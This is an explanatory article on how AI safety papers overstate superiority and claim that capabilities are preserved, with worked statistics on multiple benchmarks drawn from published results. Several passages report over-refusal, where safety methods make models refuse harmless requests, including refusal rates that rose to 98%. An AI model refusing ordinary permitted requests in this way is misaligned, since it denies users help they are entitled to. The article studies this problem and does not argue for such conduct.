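# Claims of superiority on every benchmark and of no lost capability in AI safety papers

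## How safety papers report results and what counts as an overclaim

Many AI safety papers propose methods for making language models refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Many readers read only the abstracts, where two kinds of claim are common: that the new method does better than its rivals, sometimes on every test in the paper (a superiority claim), and that it leaves the model's other abilities undamaged (a preservation claim). Readers can check both against the paper's tables, which do not always match the wording of the abstract.

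### The usual experiment

Most of these papers follow the same plan, and *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It starts from three base models, meaning models before the safety method is applied. One is from Meta's Llama family and two are from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method needs only a written safety policy. A strong language model generates requests that would violate the policy. The researchers then run two copies of the base model, one that is given the policy and one that is not, and train the copy without the policy to answer as the other would. Other papers steer the model instead of training it, by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs.

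Next come the rival methods. Wu and colleagues have five: placing the policy in the prompt, training on sample safe answers (supervised fine-tuning), and three forms of reinforcement learning. One of the three is NSPO, from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025). Every method then goes through the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Part of the result for the 7-billion-parameter model looks like this, in percent:

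| Method | Attack success, Fortress (lower is better) | Attack success, average of 4 | Compliance, XSTest (higher is better) | Accuracy, MATH500 | Accuracy, average of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.0 | 31.52 | 94.4 | 53.4 | 43.79 |
| Policy in the prompt | 43.2 | 19.29 | 85.2 | 54.2 | 44.86 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.8 | 8.03 | 81.6 | 40.4 | 38.04 |
| NSPO | 18.4 | 8.15 | 84.8 | 52.6 | 43.58 |
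| PolicyAlign | 15.4 | 6.95 | 88.8 | 54.2 | 44.58 |

Each entry is a cell: one method, on one model, on one benchmark. The full table has 168 of them, not counting the averages.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, usually as judged by another language model. Two of the four safety benchmarks here use plain harmful requests, and the other two use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The 7-billion-parameter base model already answers only 2.24% and 0.58% of the requests harmfully on the two plain benchmarks, so nearly all the change in its average attack success rate comes from the jailbreaks.

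A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by adding a "refusal direction" to the activations of four base models, which it then uses as teachers for its final models. The average attack success rate drops to between 0.00% and 0.07%, but the steered models also refuse harmless requests. This is why some papers include a column for XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared safety methods for models that take images as well as text. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on one safety dataset raised its score against a jailbreak benchmark from 88.08 to 96.32, but also raised its refusal rate on an over-sensitivity benchmark from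 27% to 98%. Not every paper reports over-refusal alongside its main results. The two main tables in *SafeSteer* cover seven safety benchmarks and five ability benchmarks, but none for over-refusal.

### The alignment tax and the double claim

The ability columns exist because safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, programming or anything else. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave an early measurement, using a 4,600-word prompt of fictional model conversations on language models of many sizes. Small models did worse with the prompt, while large ones performed about the same. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Huang and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which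 write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Two recent papers, whose first authors happen to share a surname, give formulas. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a plain difference:

tax = score of the base model − score of the aligned model

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference but sets it to zero whenever the aligned model scores higher. Under either formula, the size of the tax depends on which benchmarks are included. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *SAVeR²*, the average over five ability benchmarks falls from 65.50 to 64.82, a tax of 0.68 points. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, falls from 39.76 to 33.73, a tax of about 6 points, while the tax on MATH-500 is zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends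 measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

The tax also matters for adoption. As *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out, developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it costs little in general ability and is easy to implement. A method that makes models safer but duller is a hard sell, and so is a harmless method that is no safer than the last one. Authors therefore have reason to put both claims in one sentence, and a stock of phrases has grown up for the purpose:

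- **"Consistently outperforms."** Sun, Liu and colleagues describe their method as "consistently outperforming all comparative safety alignment methods". Read literally, that means a win in every cell. Their method does have the best safety average on all three models in the table, but a rival is ahead in some cells, for example by 99.20 to 98.40 on one jailbreak benchmark.
- **"State of the art."** Li and colleagues conclude that theirs "achieves state-of-the-art safety performance". The phrase suggests more than first place by mean score, as *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) argues.
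- **"Without sacrificing."** Rong and colleagues report gains "without sacrificing general capabilities". Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaSteer*, prefer "without compromising their general capabilities".
- **"Preserves general capabilities."** Wu and colleagues write that their method "consistently improves safety" while "preserving general capabilities".
- **"Breaking the safety-utility trade-off."** This one comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, who add that general performance holds steady or even improves.

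Such phrases often leave out the comparison they depend on. In the abstract of *PolicyAlign*, Wu and colleagues write that their method "consistently improves safety." This is true compared with the base model, since attack success falls in all twelve safety cells, but false compared with rival methods, because supervised fine-tuning does better on one of the jailbreak benchmarks for two of the three models. Someone who reads only the abstract can't tell which comparison is meant.

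### What makes a claim an overclaim

Complaints about wording in machine learning predate all of these papers. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four habits: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced a gain, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language, for instance by loosely claiming "human-level" performance. They suspected that the causes were the field's rapid growth, too few reviewers and poor incentives. They also traced the complaint back to Drew McDermott, who in 1976 scolded AI researchers for a lack of self-discipline, and to Paul Cohen and Adele Howe in 1988. The closest precedent for the present concern is probably a 2009 study by Armstrong and co-authors, which Lipton and Steinhardt cite. It found that information retrieval papers kept beating the same weak baselines,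 so a long run of reported improvements added up to very little.

An overclaim is a statement that is stronger or wider in scope than the evidence in the same paper supports. A reader can find one by comparing a sentence with the results behind it, without using anything from outside the paper. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automatic detector for overstatement, uses nearly the same definition and notes that such claims are "rarely outright false". Lipton and Steinhardt, who took several of their bad examples from their own work, wrote that showing one of the patterns they criticize does not "indict the paper's authors", and the same is true of overclaims.

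Overclaiming differs from fraud, honest error and failed replication. Someone who invents or alters results corrupts the table that a reader has to trust in order to spot an overclaim. An honest error is also a fault in the evidence. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm, which contained a convergence proof that later work showed to be incorrect. More careful wording would not have fixed the proof. When a result fails to replicate, the original claim may still have fitted its evidence, and James and colleagues point out that exaggerated framing need not be the cause.

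A true but narrow result can be hard to tell from an overclaim because both can rest on the same data. A paper might accurately report that "on three models of up to 14 billion parameters, the method lowered attack success on four benchmarks", but it would be overclaiming if it concluded from this that "the method makes language models safe". Many papers state their limits only near the end. Li and colleagues explain in a closing section that they tested only text and no model above 10 billion parameters, but they write "across diverse models" in their abstract. The disclosure counts in their favour, but someone who reads only the abstract won't see it.

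### Strength, certainty and scope

A claim can overstate the size of an effect, how certain it is, or how widely it holds, and it can overstate one of these without the others. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired findings from papers with the versions in news stories and tweets, and had annotators rate causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In one pair, the scientists had reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. The retelling changed "fathers" to "parents" and "adolescents" to "kids", and presented the correlation as causal, but it was less certain than the original because it said only that the effect "could" exist. The figures come from journalism and social media, so they do not carry over to abstracts, but rating these qualities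 separately is useful there too.

The strength of a claim can vary within a single paper. In the abstract of *SafeSteer*, Li and colleagues report "only minimal degradation" in ability, but in the method section they write that the technique "fundamentally eliminates the alignment tax". Average ability on their smaller Llama model fell from 63.61 to 62.86, which supports the first claim but not the second. In the introduction, they write that their method "significantly outperforms existing methods" on safety. That fits the averages on both Qwen models, but on each Llama model a rival has a lower average attack success rate (2.74% against 4.06% on the smaller, 2.49% against 3.54% on the larger). Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their results and answer that most of the safer rivals lose a great deal of ability. That answer holds for the smaller model, but on the larger one the safer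 rival scores 63.02 on ability, barely below *SafeSteer*'s 63.18. The abstract, which claims a superior trade-off, is the most careful part of the paper.

Certainty tends to go wrong around proofs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute which directions of change in the model's parameters matter for a few reference tasks, and remove those directions from every safety update. To a first-order approximation, the reference tasks then suffer no loss. They call this a "theoretical guarantee" that general capabilities survive. The approximation holds for small steps and for the reference tasks, which is a good deal less than every ability after a full training run. Sun, Liu and colleagues use a similar projection and write out what is left over. After all training steps, they prove,

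tax ≤ (L/2) × the sum over steps of (step size)² × (length of the update)²

where L limits how sharply the reasoning objective can bend. The right-hand side is positive, so the theorem caps the loss and leaves room for one. "Effectively eliminating the safety tax", as their abstract has it, sounds like a proof that the loss is zero, and the 7-billion-parameter model did lose 0.68 points. The word "significantly" causes similar trouble, since it has a technical meaning in statistics. Li and colleagues use it of results whose main tables contain no statistical test and no error bars.

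The limits of a claim's scope are the easiest to miss because ordinary nouns can obscure them. The "general capabilities" in the main *PolicyAlign* table are three benchmarks covering broad knowledge, graduate-level science and mathematics, with no test of programming. Wu and colleagues also trained separate versions for medicine, law and finance and tested each in its own field, where the medical version slipped from 58.9% to 57.3% on one set of exam questions. A claim may also hold only in the languages tested. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines the loss of helpfulness from alignment separately for each language, as the probability that a judge finds the unaligned model's answer more helpful than the aligned model's, and then subtracts the figure for English. A method could cause no loss in English but some in another language, and an all-English table would not show it. Similarly,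 a claim about models of many sizes may rest on few tests at a given size. The abstract of *SAVeR²* mentions models "ranging from 1.5B to 671B" parameters and reports that reasoning was uncompromised. For the 671-billion-parameter model, the main results include one ability benchmark, a test of general knowledge, on which the score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

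## What it takes to show that a method is better on every benchmark

A universal superiority claim fits on one line. If higher scores are always better (which means counting failed attacks instead of successful ones), the claim is:

for every benchmark b, every model m and every rival r, score(new method, m, b) > score(r, m, b)

The PolicyAlign experiment had eight benchmarks, three models and five rival methods, so a claim to be better on every benchmark, with every model and against every rival, would cover 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 comparisons. A method that won 119 of them would be very good, but a single loss would make the claim false.

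An author may be right that the one loss is only noise, but that defense changes the claim from one about the scores, which anyone can check by looking at the table, to one about how the methods would compare over many repeats of the experiment. This new claim needs statistics, because the narrow wins may be noise too.

### Weaker claims that sound similar

Several weaker claims are easy to mistake for the claim that a method is better on every benchmark. The next table applies them to part of the PolicyAlign results for the 7-billion-parameter model. It covers three benchmarks (Fortress, XSTest and MATH500), plus averages for the claims about averages, and three rivals (the policy in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and NSPO). Wu and colleagues did not claim superiority on every benchmark, but their results illustrate the differences between these claims well.

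| Claim | What it requires | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| Better everywhere | A win in every comparison | No: PolicyAlign and the policy in the prompt tie at 54.2 on MATH500 |
| Never worse | A win or a tie in every comparison | Yes |
| Best on most | First place on more than half of the benchmarks | Yes, on two of three |
| Best on average | The best mean score | Yes for attack success, no for accuracy (44.58 against 44.86) |
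| Better than the base model | A win over the base model on every benchmark | No: 88.8 against 94.4 on XSTest |
| Undominated | No rival at least as good on both safety and ability, and better on one | Yes |

A method that beats every rival on every benchmark also satisfies the weaker claims about rivals, but none of the weaker claims implies a win on every benchmark. Such a method does not necessarily beat the base model, because the method and all its rivals might be worse than the base model.

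Phrases such as "a superior trade-off" and "Pareto-optimal" refer to the last claim in the table. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and ability and better on at least one. Going by the averages, PolicyAlign dominates the base model, supervised fine-tuning and NSPO. It does not dominate putting the policy in the prompt, which is less safe but slightly more accurate, so both methods are undominated. Being undominated is easy to achieve, since even a model that refuses every request is undominated unless some other method reaches an attack success rate of 0%.

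### Testing "better on all"

Suppose a researcher compares a new method with one rival on N benchmarks and computes a p-value for each, meaning the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the new method were no better on that benchmark. By convention, researchers accept a win if its p-value is at most a significance level α, often 0.05. The right requirement for accepting all N wins together is less obvious.

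Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, solved this problem for quality control. One example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage and flammability. Berger's rule was to test each property separately at level α and accept the fabric only if it passed every test. Berger could not find this rule in the existing literature. Statisticians now call it the intersection-union test and usually credit Berger's 1982 article, as *Familial inference* (2022) does. The name comes from set theory, because the claim to establish is an intersection (better on the first benchmark *and* the second *and* so on) and the possibility to rule out is a union (no better on the first *or* the second *or* some other).

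This rule needs no correction for multiple testing, although running many tests usually calls for a stricter threshold on each. Suppose the universal claim is false. Then on at least one benchmark, say the fourth, the new method is no better than its rival. A researcher accepts the claim only after finding a win on every benchmark, including the fourth. The fourth test produces a false win with probability at most α, so the probability of wrongly accepting the claim is also at most α.

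The proof does not assume that the tests are independent. This made it useful for the nine fabric measurements, some of which were counts, some continuous and some probably correlated, and it makes it just as useful for benchmarks with different scoring rules and overlapping content. The error rate is highest when the method only equals its rival on one benchmark and is far better on all the others. If it only equals its rival on two independent benchmarks, both tests have to give a false positive, and the probability of that is α², as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes. With α at 0.05, that is 0.25%.

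Requiring a significant result on every benchmark reduces power, which is the probability of detecting an advantage that really exists. Drug regulators have the same difficulty when a treatment must work on several symptoms. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of two independent tests with 80% power each. The chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With ten such tests, one per benchmark, the chance that all succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%, even if the method really is better on all ten.

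The claim "better on at least one benchmark" has the opposite problem, because every additional benchmark adds another chance of a false win. This claim does need a correction. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. The table below shows how both problems grow with the number of benchmarks. The second column is calculated with 80% power per test, and the third with a 2.5% chance of a false win per test and no correction.

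| Independent comparisons | Chance of confirming "better on all" when it is true | Chance of finding "better on at least one" when the method is better on none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 64% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 12% |
| 10 | 11% | 22% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 53% |

Comparing a method with a single rival on ten benchmarks, using three models, already produces thirty comparisons, which is not unusual. For an 80% chance of confirming wins on just ten independent benchmarks, a researcher would need about 98% power on each, which takes roughly twice as many test items as 80% power. Real benchmarks are usually correlated, which lowers this requirement. Researchers can't add items to a fixed benchmark, so they would have to choose larger benchmarks or make a smaller claim.

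According to *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), researchers may raise the significance threshold for the individual tests to make up for the low power. The FDA rejects even a small rise, from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07, because it would weaken the evidence for each effect. Its objection seems right for safety papers too, because someone who reads "better on every benchmark" may care about only one benchmark and will expect the evidence for it to meet the usual standard.

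*More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) introduces two tests that have more power than the simple rule at the same error rate, provided the tests on the individual benchmarks are independent. With two benchmarks and α at 0.05, the first test gains power by accepting "better on both" whenever the two p-values fall in the same band of width 0.05, up to 0.5. P-values of 0.12 and 0.13 would pass, while 0.04 and 0.12 would fail, although the second pair is stronger evidence. Few readers of a safety paper would accept a test that does this. Among tests in which stronger evidence can never turn a pass into a fail, the simple rule is the most powerful available in the setting the paper studies.

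### Counting the benchmarks on which a method is better

It is usually too hard to show that a method is better on every dataset, and hardly worth saying that it is better on at least one. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) proposed a middle option, which is to estimate the number of datasets on which the method is really better. NLP researchers often estimated this number by counting the datasets with a p-value of at most 0.05. Dror and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons of two equally good methods, each on 100 datasets. The correct number was always zero, but this count was above zero in 96% of the comparisons.

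Their alternative, which adapts work by Benjamini and Heller from 2008, asks whether the method is better on at least u of the N datasets, for each u in turn. The p-value for that statement is:

(N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest of the N p-values)

The multiplier accounts for the worst case, in which the u − 1 smallest p-values belong to the only real wins found so far. The researcher must then find at least one more among the remaining N − u + 1 datasets, which requires a Bonferroni correction for that many tests. When u is 1, this is the ordinary correction for "at least one". When u is N, the multiplier is 1 and the formula is the intersection-union test.

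Take five benchmarks with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30:

| "Better on at least…" | u-th smallest p-value | Multiplier | Bonferroni result | Fisher result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.032 | 0.0009 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The researcher reads down the Bonferroni column and stops at the first result above 0.05, which is in the third row, so the estimate is two benchmarks. The simple count would have been four. If the new method also scored higher on the fifth benchmark, an author who looked only at scores would have reported five out of five. The estimate is deliberately cautious, since the probability that it exceeds the true number is at most α. To identify the two benchmarks, Dror and colleagues recommend a related method,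 the Holm procedure, which here selects those with p-values of 0.001 and 0.008.

The last column uses Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values from the u-th smallest upwards instead of using only one. It multiplies the sum of their natural logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Here it gives an estimate of three. It has more power because several fairly small p-values can add up to strong evidence, but it is valid only if the datasets are independent. In a second simulation by Dror and colleagues, where some datasets were correlated and there were again no real differences, Fisher's method gave too high a count 23% of the time, compared with 5% for Bonferroni.

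Safety benchmarks are often not independent. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, combines and extends ten earlier safety benchmarks, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). A jailbreak benchmark may also consist of disguised versions of another benchmark's requests. The Bonferroni version is therefore the safer choice for most safety papers.

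The choice of counting method can change the result a lot. Dror and colleagues reanalysed published scores for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The parser Mate scored higher than the parser Redshift on all seven kinds of text, by 0.36 to 1.02 points. Only two of the seven p-values were below 0.05, and the largest was 0.17, so the data did not establish a win on all seven. The Bonferroni estimate of the number of kinds of text on which Mate was better was one, and the Fisher estimate, which the researchers considered appropriate for these datasets, was five. A universal claim can still pass the test when the differences are large enough. Mate led a third parser, SpaCy, by 1.37 to 2.63 points, no p-value was above 0.001, and every counting method gave seven out of seven.

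### Ties, small wins and "up to"

An exact tie disproves the claim that a method is "better on every benchmark" but not the claim that it is "never worse". Ties are common at the ends of a scale. If a rival already has an attack success rate of 0% on some benchmark, no method can beat it there, so any claim to be better on every benchmark is false if it covers that one.

Wins can also be smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same experiment. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the data, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models five times on the same harmless data, changing only the seed, and tested them on SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another 82%, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. Part of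 the gap may have come from randomness in the answers, since even a single unchanged model got different scores when the researchers tested it repeatedly.

The error bars in most papers, where there are any, do not include the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the uncertainty from the choice of items alone at about 3.4 points either way on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the variation between training runs at roughly twice that. It admits to having reported "differences finer than our ruler could resolve". A p-value based on the test items of one trained model can show that this model is better than another. To show that the *method* is better, researchers have to train several models with each method.

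Large gains can exceed the variation between repeated runs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a safety method that rescales some of a model's weights. The paper's main results came from single runs, so the researchers repeated one evaluation five times on each of six models, using 100 prompts from an automated attack. Seed variation reached 4.8 points, and the gain was far larger than the variation on every model. The researchers didn't retrain anything, so the repeats cover only randomness in the attack and the answers. They also concluded that seed variation alone could explain small differences between single-run scores elsewhere in the paper.

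Small wins can be meaningful when they are consistent. If a new method and its rival were equally good and every benchmark were a coin toss, the new method would win all ten only once in 1,024 tries. Ten narrow wins out of ten are therefore good evidence that the new method has an advantage somewhere, if the benchmarks are independent and the result doesn't come from one lucky training run. They fall well short of showing a real difference on each benchmark. A fair description would be "ahead on all ten benchmarks, mostly by less than the variation between runs".

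"Up to" claims are easier to support, because one good result is enough. "Reduces attacks by up to 60%" gives the largest reduction in any cell of the results table, and it can be true even if every other cell shows no reduction. The largest of several noisy results also tends to be inflated by luck. The phrase is more useful for bad news, because readers need to know how large an error was. "Seeds changed the score by up to 4.8 points" means that no change was larger. When a paper reports gains, readers would rather know the smallest one.

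### "Matches or beats"

On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT), a safety method published in May 2026, is a good test case for these distinctions. The model answers a prompt that might lead it astray, such as a question with a wrong hint from the user. A copy of the model, given a better version of the prompt, then scores each word of the answer, and training makes the first model's answers more like the copy's. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning on answers the copy wrote in advance. The researchers compared the two on sycophancy (giving in to a user's wrong suggestion), jailbreaks and safety awareness (mentioning a hazard the user has overlooked), with three models for each.

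According to the abstract, OPCT "outperforms its SFT counterpart on all safety desiderata" across three model families (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). This holds for sycophancy on every model and measure in the results table, but not for jailbreaks. Against an attacker trained to break each model, the attack success rates were 0.0% for OPCT and 16.9% for SFT on the first model, 1.2% and 12.0% on the second, and 0.0% for both on the third. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, OPCT tied on one model, won on one and lost on one (1.1% to 0.0%). On safety awareness, the abstract itself reports two wins and a match. The claim is true if you average the results for each of the three aims over the models, but it isn't true of every model. The paper's conclusion omits the match and says that OPCT did better on safety awareness "across model families".

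The paper also reports what happened to the models' other abilities, and here the researchers write that OPCT "matches or beats the comparator on every (task, family, benchmark) cell". They add in the same sentence that the cells favouring the comparator all fall within the 95% confidence interval. In other words, they count a loss as a match if it is small enough to be noise. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, after jailbreak training, in percent, with the intervals in brackets:

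| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuning | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 57.1 | 16.7 (12.1–22.5) | 37.9 (31.4–44.8) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 80.8 | 57.4 (53.0–61.7) | 59.2 (54.8–63.4) |
| IFEval (following instructions), scored by prompt | 84.1 | 76.9 (73.2–80.2) | 76.2 (72.4–79.6) |
| IFEval, scored by instruction | 88.1 | 82.3 (79.5–84.7) | 80.3 (77.5–82.9) |

OPCT scored lower than fine-tuning in both IFEval rows, by 0.7 and 2.0 points. It won the other ten of the twelve such comparisons across all three models. But if small losses count as matches, small wins should too. On that basis, OPCT won seven comparisons clearly, with intervals that do not overlap, and the other five were too close to call. An accurate claim would be that OPCT was clearly better in seven of twelve comparisons and clearly worse in none, which is a good result.

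"Matches" suggests more than this, namely that the two methods are equally good. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that they are, because, as the FDA points out, the sample may simply have been too small. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and the intervals around its scores extend up to 7 points either way, so a method could be several points worse and still "match" its rival. Under this rule, a match is easier to achieve on a smaller benchmark, where the intervals are wider and the evidence is weaker. Showing that two methods are about equal requires deciding in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test items, not variation between training runs, and the researchers list just one OPCT training run per model for each task.

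The phrase also doesn't cover methods outside the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they tested OPCT only against other forms of consistency training, not against common approaches such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A method can also match or beat a poor rival while doing a lot of damage to the model. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT beat fine-tuning on both science and mathematics, but it scored 19 and 22 points below the base model.

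## What a top average score shows

Few methods win on every benchmark, so many authors rely on the average. But a method can have the best average while scoring below a rival on most benchmarks. Suppose a new method scores 1 point below its rival on each of four benchmarks and 10 points above it on a fifth. Its average is then (10 − 4) / 5 = 1.2 points higher.

Reporting this average would be accurate. An abstract overclaims when it turns the highest average into "better" or "state of the art". *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, found "state of the art" in roughly 20% to 40% of the 2025 abstracts at six large AI conferences. YongKyung Oh, who wrote the paper, takes the phrase to suggest a real lead on most tasks.

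### Why averages mislead

Machine learning researchers have known about this problem since at least 2006, when *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gave two reasons to distrust averages across datasets. A point on one dataset may not be comparable to a point on another, and one extreme result can outweigh all the others. Demšar made an exception for closely related problems, such as medical databases on the same disease from different institutions.

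The ability benchmarks in safety papers are rarely that closely related. Random guessing scores about 50% on a test with two possible answers, 25% on one with four, and close to zero on a set of hard mathematics problems, so a gain of 5 points means something different on each. Zhang and Hardt (2024) also point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that an average gives more credit for progress on tests that are easier to improve on.

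Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods. The researcher takes the difference between the methods on each dataset, ranks these differences by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses. The two sums should be similar if neither method is better. In Demšar's example, which compared two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets, the wins summed to 93 and the losses to 12. This difference is significant at the 5% level, which for 14 datasets requires the smaller sum to be 21 or less. A huge win still counts for more than a narrow one, but only through its rank, so it can't outweigh all the other results.

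The sign test is simpler and weaker, because it counts wins and ignores their size. For a significant result, it requires wins on 9 of 10 datasets, or 15 of 20. Some researchers count a win only if it is statistically significant on that dataset, but Demšar objected that this discards the evidence from small, consistent wins.

Most safety papers compare a new method with several rivals. For this case Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset and then compares their average ranks. If the test finds a difference somewhere, a follow-up test looks for the pairs responsible. When the only question is whether a new method differs from its rivals, its average rank must differ from a rival's by at least

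critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q depends on k. PolicyAlign and its five rivals make six methods, tested on eight benchmarks. That gives q = 2.576 and a critical difference of about 2.4 places. With so few benchmarks the formula is only approximate, but it shows how little such a table can establish. A method that came first on all eight would be significantly better than a rival that averaged fourth place, but not than one that always came second. The sign test, applied to those two methods alone, would accept eight wins out of eight.

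### Three checks on a lead

Oh proposes three simpler checks, which anyone can run on a published table. Take two methods, call the one with the higher average the leader, and write dᵢ for its lead on benchmark i, which is negative where it loses. With N benchmarks, the checks are:

- **Effect size** = (mean of the dᵢ) / (standard deviation of the dᵢ). A value below 0.2 means that the average lead is small compared with how much the lead varies from one benchmark to the next.
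- **Win rate** = (number of benchmarks where dᵢ is above zero) / N. Ties do not count as wins. A value below 0.6 means that the leader does not win consistently.
- **Breakdown point** = (smallest number of benchmarks whose removal reverses the order of the averages) / N. A value below 0.2 means that the lead depends on a few favourable benchmarks.

A reader can find the breakdown point without searching through combinations of benchmarks, by removing the one with the leader's largest lead, then the next largest, until the order flips. No other choice of benchmarks flips it sooner, because an average is a sum divided by a count.

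In the invented example above, the mean lead is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 4.9, so the effect size is about 0.24, which narrowly passes. The win rate is 0.2, which clearly fails. Removing one of the five benchmarks reverses the order, so the breakdown point is 0.2.

The name "effect size" is slightly misleading, because the check does not measure whether a lead is large enough to matter. A method that led by 0.1 to 0.3 points on each of ten benchmarks would easily pass all three checks because its lead hardly varies, but few users would notice the improvement.

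### One benchmark that carries an average

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) provides a real safety example. Refusals in many models depend heavily on a small set of neurons, which an attacker who can edit the model can switch off. The researchers switch these neurons off a few at a time while training the model to keep refusing, so it has to learn to refuse without them. At the end, they turn the original neurons back on.

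They tested four models before and after this training on five benchmarks of what they call utility. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, WinoGrande and HellaSwag test common sense, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
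|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | −1.50 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +9.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.67 | +3.00 | +2.32 | −0.37 | +14.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.60 | +1.03 | −2.02 | −3.15 | +13.78 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.09 | −0.79 | −1.18 | +0.69 | +11.75 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the average change is

(0.60 + 1.03 − 2.02 − 3.15 + 13.78) / 5 = 10.24 / 5 = +2.05

An author could truthfully write that the method raised average utility by 2 points. Without TruthfulQA, the average is

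(0.60 + 1.03 − 2.02 − 3.15) / 4 = −3.54 / 4 = −0.89

The next table repeats the calculation for every model and adds the three checks, with the trained model as the leader and the original as its rival. The last column gives the Wilcoxon rank sums, which leave out Gemma's single tie, as Demšar advises.

| Model | Average change | Without TruthfulQA | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Rank sums, gains and losses |
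|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.72 | −1.38 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 and 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.11 | +0.32 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 and 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.05 | −0.89 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8 and 7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +2.08 | −0.34 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7 and 8 |

The average score rises for all four models, but without TruthfulQA it falls for three of them. For those three, the rank sums of gains and losses are nearly equal, and for two of them the losses are slightly larger. The fourth model, Llama-3-8B, keeps only a tenth of its average gain when TruthfulQA is excluded.

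Llama-3.2-3B's win rate and breakdown point fall exactly on the thresholds, so the verdict depends on whether a value equal to the threshold counts as a pass. With five benchmarks, the breakdown point can't be lower than 0.2, because removing one benchmark removes a fifth of them. Naming the benchmark whose removal reverses the result is more informative for a table this small. The Wilcoxon test also can't reach the 5% level with this few benchmarks, even if every result goes the same way.

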